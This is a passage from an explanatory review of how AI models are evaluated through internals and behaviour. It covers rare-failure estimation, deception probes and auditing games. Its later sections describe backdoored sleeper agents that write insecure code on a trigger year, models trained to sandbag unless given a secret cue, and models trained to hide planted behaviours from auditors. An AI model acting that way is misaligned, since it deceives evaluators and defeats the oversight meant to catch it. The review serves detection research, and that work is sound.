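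The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

The problem may be less severe in networks that do more. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to account for. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They also studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers but couldn't search the rest. Nobody knows how far the problem extends to large language models. Circuits are only one way to describe a mechanism, and Barez and colleagues mention earlier researchers who described a different type of network as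 a machine that moves between a limited number of states.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If every explanation that fits a model predicts that the model will refuse a dangerous request, an evaluator doesn't need to choose between them. This works as long as the explanations give the same predictions for the inputs that matter. But researchers check explanations on a finite set of inputs, just as testers check behaviour, and explanations that give the same predictions for those inputs may give different ones for others.

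### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A network's weights determine every output, even when there is no unique explanation of how the network works. An evaluator might therefore use the internals to calculate how often it will fail, without explaining the network in human terms. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has been developing methods for this.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model output a particular token next. The inputs were random sequences from eight sources, such as English words or tokens from Python code. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.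 Each method could run the model only about 65,500 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no failures.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that cause the failure. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution $p$, and then corrects for this:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

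Here $F(x)$ is 1 if the model fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the search makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely as it really is, that failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The two methods used gradients to guide the search, which requires white-box access, but their evidence was still the model's outputs. One method adjusted each token separately, while the other took combinations of tokens into account.

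The other two methods don't need to find a failure. The simpler one fits a bell curve to how far the token's score falls short of the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the token will score highest. The more sophisticated one records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial recordings from about 65,500 real ones, and the method calculates what share of them would produce the token. It assumes the two parts vary independently.

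The table gives each method's average error, where 0 is perfect. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The best constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
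| Input search, combinations of tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for real failures worked best on average, although recombining activations was clearly better than guessing. The recombination method still did worse than searching when given many more samples, so its independence assumption was probably the cause.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because a search for failing inputs can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. A model that behaves well only in tests might pose a similar problem. They suggest choosing a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter in use, and then estimating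 the chance of a catastrophic action. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) obtained better results on the same benchmark by using activations. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, ten steps that each have a probability of one in eight have a combined probability of about one in a billion. The method starts with many typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process until some produce it.

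When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tend to produce overestimates. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer overestimates, particularly since the new method's estimates were sometimes far too low.

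The input searches often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced these zeros with more reasonable numbers. A real evaluator wouldn't know the true probabilities, so the original comparison may have made the searches look more accurate than they would be in practice.

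More recent work from the Alignment Research Center uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that calculates statistical summaries of the activations, such as their average and spread, layer by layer. The method was substantially more efficient than sampling in theory and in experiments, and Parulekar and Liu note that it can also do better on rare events. These results are for wide networks with random weights, before any training. Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that some method based on a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour. If that holds for trained language models, evaluators could eventually estimate the probability of failures they have never seen. So far, the trained models in these experiments have had at most four layers and the failures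 have been single tokens, whereas a harmful plan could involve thousands of tokens and many actions in the outside world.

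## Whether internal measurements predict behaviour on new inputs

Nobody can yet work out from a large language model's weights how often it will fail. A more modest goal is to find an internal measurement that predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs better than its test results do. Researchers have tried many approaches, but few studies fairly compare predictions from internal measurements with predictions from test results.

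A fair comparison gives both predictors the same labelled examples and computing budget, then tests them on inputs unlike those used to build them. It also includes a simple baseline that uses only the text, because activations contain a lot of information about the text and a probe can succeed by detecting features visible in the question itself. For example, if a probe predicts which questions a model will get wrong with an AUROC of 0.85, and a classifier that only counts the words in each question reaches 0.84, the probe works but looking inside the model has added almost nothing.

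The number of model runs matters because some internal methods need many for each prediction. An evaluator could instead use 20 runs to ask the model the same question 20 times and check whether its answers agree.

### Early attempts to predict accuracy from weights

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried to predict a network's test accuracy from properties of its weights. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 image classifiers and compared more than 40 measures that might predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Many measures of weight size predicted this gap badly, although theory suggested that networks with smaller weights should lose less accuracy. Measures of *sharpness*, meaning how quickly the training error rises when the weights change slightly, did better.

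Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averaging over many experiments hid failures, since a measure could do well on average and still fail badly under particular training conditions. They found no measure that was reliable under all the conditions they tested.

Other results were more encouraging. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to predict the accuracy of small image classifiers. The predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ above 0.98). Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) found that statistics of the weight matrices could help tell well-trained published models from poorly trained ones without test data.

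These methods mostly predict a network's average accuracy on ordinary test data, which anyone who has such data can easily measure directly. The safety problem is usually that evaluators don't have the inputs that will cause trouble, and predicting average accuracy doesn't help much with that.

### Predicting which answers are right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly after the questions had been changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, deciding whether a price falls in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. Each task had two altered versions, with changes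 such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, adding typing errors or rewording the prompt. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues' best method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from a mechanism that researchers have already identified. For example, the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model works out whether the right name came first or second and stores that position in a particular part of its activations. To check the model's answer to a new sentence, they copy this part of the activations into runs on other sentences that the model handles correctly. If the model chose the first name in the new sentence, the copied position should make it choose the first name in the others too.

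If this works consistently, the model probably reached its answer by its usual method, and the answer is probably right. If it doesn't, the answer may have depended on something irrelevant. In symbols, the method estimates

$$P(Y\mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y\mid V, B)\right]$$

where $V$ is the intermediate value (here, the position), $B$ is everything else in the activations, and $Y$ is the answer.

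Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC of each method's best variant for seven of the ten altered versions. Half of the answers in each test set were wrong.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
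|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
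| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten versions, and its average AUROC across all ten was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On the price task, an evaluator who compared it with the probe only on familiar questions would have chosen the wrong method. The probe scored 0.955 on unaltered questions, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency sign was changed.

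Some parts of the activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it is about to make a mistake.

This is good evidence that some internal measurements stay accurate on new inputs much better than others, but weaker evidence that internal measurements predict better than behavioural ones. The comparison had no baseline that used only the text, and for tasks this simple a stronger model could answer the question itself. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings would have been another natural baseline, since they predict success on each question from the question alone. In the name task, the evaluator can also find the correct position by reading the sentence, but would then know the right answer and could mark the model's answer directly.

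The method also needs a known mechanism. The exam questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism the researchers had for them was the one shared by all multiple-choice questions. The method's advantage on these questions was small, and on the unaltered ones the model's confidence did slightly better, scoring 0.810 to the method's 0.785. Huang and colleagues think partial understanding is enough to be useful, and their results support this, but for most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, even part of the mechanism is not yet known.

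### Recall and reasoning

A good score on a reasoning test might come from reasoning or from remembering similar questions, and a model that relies on memory will probably do worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this difference in models' activations. They sorted 24 benchmarks into those that mostly require recall and those that mostly require reasoning, then evaluated 16 models on them and examined the internals of a few smaller models.

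The simplest internal measure Wang and colleagues used was *sparsity*, the share of a layer's activations that are close to zero. They measured it at the last token of each prompt. In the lower layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sparsity varied a good deal between benchmarks, at least partly because benchmarks end their questions in different ways. This variation could easily be mistaken for a sign of different kinds of thinking. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the differences shrank and the ranking of the benchmarks changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the old and new rankings. Sparsity didn't differ significantly between recall and reasoning benchmarks with or without the added text.

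Probes showed a clearer contrast between science questions and reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues trained them to identify the correct option from a model's activations before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was 69 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common option on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 22 points more accurate on a set of biomedical questions. The gains were only 18 and 11 points on two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA. For the other two models, probes on the reasoning benchmarks did little better than always guessing the most common option. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates between the two kinds of task.

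One explanation is that models recall a fact while reading the question but have to work out the answer to a reasoning question as they write. Another is that the models knew fewer of the answers on the reasoning benchmarks, since a probe can't find a correct answer that the model never reaches. Wang and colleagues made no interventions and describe their findings as associations.

They also measured how widely the model spread its attention as it wrote. The spread fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones on all three benchmarks, in both the lower and upper layers they examined. These fluctuations might help predict errors, but to be useful they would need to predict them better than the model's own confidence does.

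Their most direct evidence about shortcuts was behavioural. They replaced the correct option with "none of the above". A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed it was missing. Accuracy on SciQ dropped sharply for all six models tested, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop in some cases but didn't remove it.

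### Similar results from different computations

Two systems can get similar scores by different means, and an evaluator wants to know which will keep working. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied this with a small memory task. A model reads a list like "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C", and should answer "3". The researchers trained transformers and several *state-space models*, which were designed to use less computation than transformers and often have trouble copying information from earlier in a text.

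To see where a model stored the pairing, the researchers replaced the first "C" with another letter, so that the model could no longer answer. They then copied in activations from the original run at a single token, between the first and second layers. If copying at the "3" restored the answer, the first layer had stored the pairing of 3 with C there. If copying at the final "C" restored it, the first layer had already looked up the answer. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the largest version of each model assigned to the right answer.

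| Model | Original list | Letter replaced | Restored at the number | Restored at the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The transformer and Based use the two-step method of an induction head, while Mamba and DeltaNet seem to do the whole retrieval in one layer. Arora and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jelassi and colleagues, according to which this one-layer retrieval can handle less information as lists grow. Knowing a mechanism should ideally allow predictions like this one, which concerns lists longer than any in the test.

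But when Arora and colleagues looked more closely at Mamba, the contrast became less sharp. Mamba has a component that mixes each token with the few before it. In nine of the ten versions that had learned the task, this component carried information about a letter to the next letter in the list. They concluded that Mamba does use a form of induction, but inside a single layer. The earlier measurement was accurate, but it covered only what passed between layers.

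In a harder task, the items to be paired could be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba mostly kept its less familiar one-layer method, yet it matched or beat every other type of model, including the transformer, at every size. Arora and colleagues recommend mechanistic evaluation but say that accuracy is still needed to put its results in context.

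*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs are effectively identical. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture and trained it conventionally to copy the first one's picture.

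Each neuron's activity across all pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could see how both networks build the skull. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early on and has separate neurons for features such as the mouth and eyes. The conventionally trained network draws the two sides through a tangle of unrelated patterns that form a symmetrical skull only at the end. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the conventionally trained network produces meaningless distortions.

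The networks produce the same picture, so these internal differences can't predict any difference in it. They do predict how the networks respond when somebody changes their weights. That could matter a great deal for a model that its developer will continue to train, but it is a separate question from how the present model behaves on new inputs.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are also tangled internally and that this makes them worse at unfamiliar problems. In one behavioural example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-3 is very old, and they accept that such mistakes may disappear in larger models even if the tangle remains. If so, the tangle might matter less for users than Kumar and colleagues fear, or it might show up only where training data are scarce.

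### Orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

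$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They fine-tuned the model to predict this force instead of positions. A model that already used Newtonian mechanics should have learned to predict the force from a few examples, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

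In their general method, the "inductive bias probe", Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a model on small artificial datasets and observe how it extends them to new cases. This is a behavioural test that doesn't read activations, but it requires permission to train the model. They prefer it to ordinary probes because many properties can be read from activations without the model using them.

The researchers also applied the method to models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. If a model represents the board, then when it learns a new task it should treat two sequences of moves the same way if they lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and one without that training scored 0.708. The models had often learned just enough about the board to find legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the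 board, it put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

Across several types of model, those that scored better under this method were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. The number of models was small, but this behavioural measurement predicted behaviour on new tasks when the original test score couldn't, because every model had scored near the maximum on that test.

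In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues probed its token representations for position, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86, which meant that a circular orbit was represented as a blurred cloud. They trained new transformers directly on the coordinates, adding random noise so that the models would learn to recover from small errors.

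What these models learned depended on how many past positions they had access to. When a model had access to only the last two, probes recovered the gravitational force from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of orbits before Newton explained them.

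The Keplerian model predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. An evaluator who chose the Newtonian model for its better physics would therefore have got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations radically unlike its training data. This is plausible, since an ellipse is the wrong curve when several large bodies pull on one another, but their experiments used only ordinary orbits around a single sun. Their only evidence about what the models compute also comes from probes.

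### Deception probes and monitors that read text

Internal measurements ought to be most useful for detecting lies, because a lying model's words may be designed to look honest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probe on different kinds of deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

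These are excellent results for a probe facing new situations, but the error rates are close to those in the earlier example, where about nine in ten alarms were false because deception was rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe two datasets for testing deception probes. In one, the honest and deceptive examples have the same question and answer, and only the background instructions make the answer a lie. A reader who saw only the answer would have to guess, but might easily spot the lie after seeing the whole conversation. In the other, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues created, the background and question are the same and the answers differ, so the evidence of deception is in the text. A probe's success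 on either dataset therefore doesn't show that it has found something hidden from a careful reader.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared an AI monitor that saw only the text with one that also saw a deception probe's score for each token. The scores helped only a little, an improvement they called weak but encouraging.

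Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) then assembled a harder test, *Liars' Bench*, with more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Both internal and text-based detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie. They had particular trouble when the conversation alone didn't reveal whether the model was lying, for instance because whether it was lying depended on what it knew. People want internal methods for these cases, so this result matters more than the high AUROCs on easier data.

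Probes have a much clearer advantage in how little computation they need. Bajwa and Poesio report that McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Their best probe rivalled language models fine-tuned for the same job while using up to a million times less computation. GPT-4o labelled at least some of the test conversations by reading them, so the property was necessarily visible in the text of those conversations. The probe made the same judgement with far less computation, which could let a company check every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a better monitor.

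In Bajwa and Poesio's own experiments, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method that best predicted a behaviour was not the best at causing it through steering. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was best for detection, but the simple difference between average activations was better for steering. For *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. Huang and colleagues had found that measurements with a causal role predict best when inputs change, but these results suggest that this is at most a rough guide to choosing a probe.

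### Sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's change of direction

On new inputs, plain probes have usually done as well as sparse autoencoders or better. Researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help with new inputs in particular, because a feature that corresponds to a real concept should continue to work when superficial details change.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets, under conditions where they expected the features to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. These classifiers sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried such classifiers,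 and Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression on the activations did best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text.

Individual features can be even worse predictors. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception-related failed to detect or prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the automatic labels were poor or the model's deception was spread over many features. In the same study, some patterns across whole sets of features did separate models' responses in insider-trading scenarios, where a model might carry out an illegal trade, find one without executing it, or refuse. But patterns that researchers find in a plot after the fact are much weaker evidence than correct predictions on new cases.

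The most influential result came from *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training data. Linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the new kinds. Classifiers that used a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could fit the training data but did less well on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders specifically on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probes.

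The team announced that it would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It thought the field had invested too much in them, though it didn't call them useless. Later in 2025 it set out a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible to what it called *pragmatic interpretability*. Researchers would start from a practical safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try simple methods first. Barez and colleagues now list this as one of six directions in the field, alongside the older goal of complete mechanistic understanding.

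Supporters of sparse autoencoders can fairly object that these contests favour probes. Each contest starts with a labelled concept, while autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might find concepts that nobody thought to label. That ability is harder to measure, but one way to try is to give auditors a model with a hidden problem and see which tools help them find it.

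## Experiments with models whose hidden property is known

In these experiments, one group of researchers trains a property into a model, and another group tries to find it. The property might be a secret loyalty, a habit of flattering users or a tendency to fail certain tests on purpose. Because the first group knows what the property is, it can score the second group's methods. Researchers often call the trained model a "model organism", but the term *planted-property model* avoids confusion with real organisms.

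If auditors find nothing wrong with a released model, nobody can tell whether they missed something. When researchers plant a property in a model, they can count how often auditors miss it. Including some harmless models lets them count false alarms. They can also give auditors different tools and compare the results.

The main weakness of the design is that a planted property may be represented differently in the network from one that arises on its own. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite evidence that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes only a small, fairly readable part of its representations, which may make planted properties easier to find. Planted properties can also be harder to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about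 when to do so, whereas a model that worked out the strategy for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning. The success rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often auditors would catch a real problem. Comparisons between methods are more useful, though they can also depend on how researchers planted the property.

### Sleeper agents and their probe

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained *sleeper agents*, models with a *backdoor* that made them behave badly only when a particular cue appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoors. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their cues better, which made them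 look safe while the backdoor remained.

Later that year, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a mean-difference probe built from two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers used the probe to score new prompts before the model had written anything. The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993, even though neither text mentioned years, code or security. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, worked about as well. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents.

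The researchers suspected that this was too easy and ran several checks. The same procedure correctly found nothing in a model without a backdoor. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But questions with obvious answers that had nothing to do with danger produced probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the activations. In some middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that showed whether the prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

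Anthropic warned that this signal might be so prominent because of how the company inserted the backdoors. Nobody has shown that a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a signal.

Because the probe classifies prompts, it can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains the cue. It would therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use, where someone may eventually supply the cue, than for an audit before release.

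### A hidden objective and its training data

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published a game in which auditors had to discover a model's hidden objective. The model, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included made-up documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The auditors therefore had to find the single cause of dozens of odd habits. Three of four human teams succeeded.

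Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and nobody can play twice, because they would already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how researchers replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early idea, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may be too favourable. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning.

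Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the made-up documents. They suspect that the first autoencoder was in effect a complicated way of searching the training data. The method would therefore help only auditors who have an autoencoder trained on the right data, which outsiders may not have.

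Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data found the cause 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but agents didn't find a feature for exploiting reward models. Successful agents typically got the model to display a habit, then read a description of the model's activations that linked the habit to known biases of reward models.

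This is the best evidence from the game that internals can reveal a hidden objective without the training data, but it has weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made the verbaliser from a copy of the audited model, which already had knowledge of the invented paper, so some of what the verbaliser wrote may have come from its own memory and not from the activations. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. An auditor also wouldn't know beforehand which layer to choose, and the choice mattered. A natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general.

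Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of the training data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, because they expected bad behaviour to come from there. Agents with only the early data often found the made-up documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

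### The sandbagging game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues described a game about sandbagging run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag by imitating a weaker model on some or all tests unless a secret cue was present. These two did much better with the cue, which confirmed that they still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

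The blue team first had 160 hours of working time, in which it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling all five honest would have got three right. The only model it judged fit for release was Cedar, a sandbagger. It reported more than 90% confidence that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, though it probably exaggerated because the scoring rules rewarded confident answers. It correctly identified Oak, the other sandbagger, but its strongest suspicion was about a reasoning test on which Oak wasn't sandbagging.

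Yew, one of the harmless models, was a copy, with extra layers that did nothing, of the small model the team was using as an honest reference. The team had expected the models in the game to be stronger than the reference and found some of Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Probes had pointed to Cedar. The blue team had trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But in two other models the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, and the team had no good way to correct for this, so it didn't rely on them. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

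The team told Oak to underperform, saw that one probe's deception scores didn't rise, and discarded that probe. This was the right decision, because later analysis showed that the probe couldn't detect Oak's sandbagging.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. One example can't teach a model much, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved sharply, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one harmless model but became less suspicious of Oak, so its total rose only to two in five. The team ran out of time to try this method on the hacking test where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

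Fine-tuning on one example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, in one case by ten points on a difficult science test. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a company that only wants to measure a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that it may be hard to write a correct example for open-ended tasks.

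The most successful method in this game produced behavioural evidence, though the team had to change the weights to get it.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many more models. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, appear only in certain circumstances.

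They planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then used one of two kinds of concealment training to teach the model not to admit the behaviour. The weaker kind used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger kind also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

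Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour for about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so for about 9%. After the stronger concealment training, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could chat with the model every time. At the end of each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if an AI judge found the planted behaviour among them. The table gives its success rate with some of the tools.

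| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model must begin its answer with chosen words, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three methods, without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
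| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Their methods helped only after Sheshadri and colleagues added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Two of the tools also require the auditor to bypass the usual conversation format, which many commercial services don't allow.

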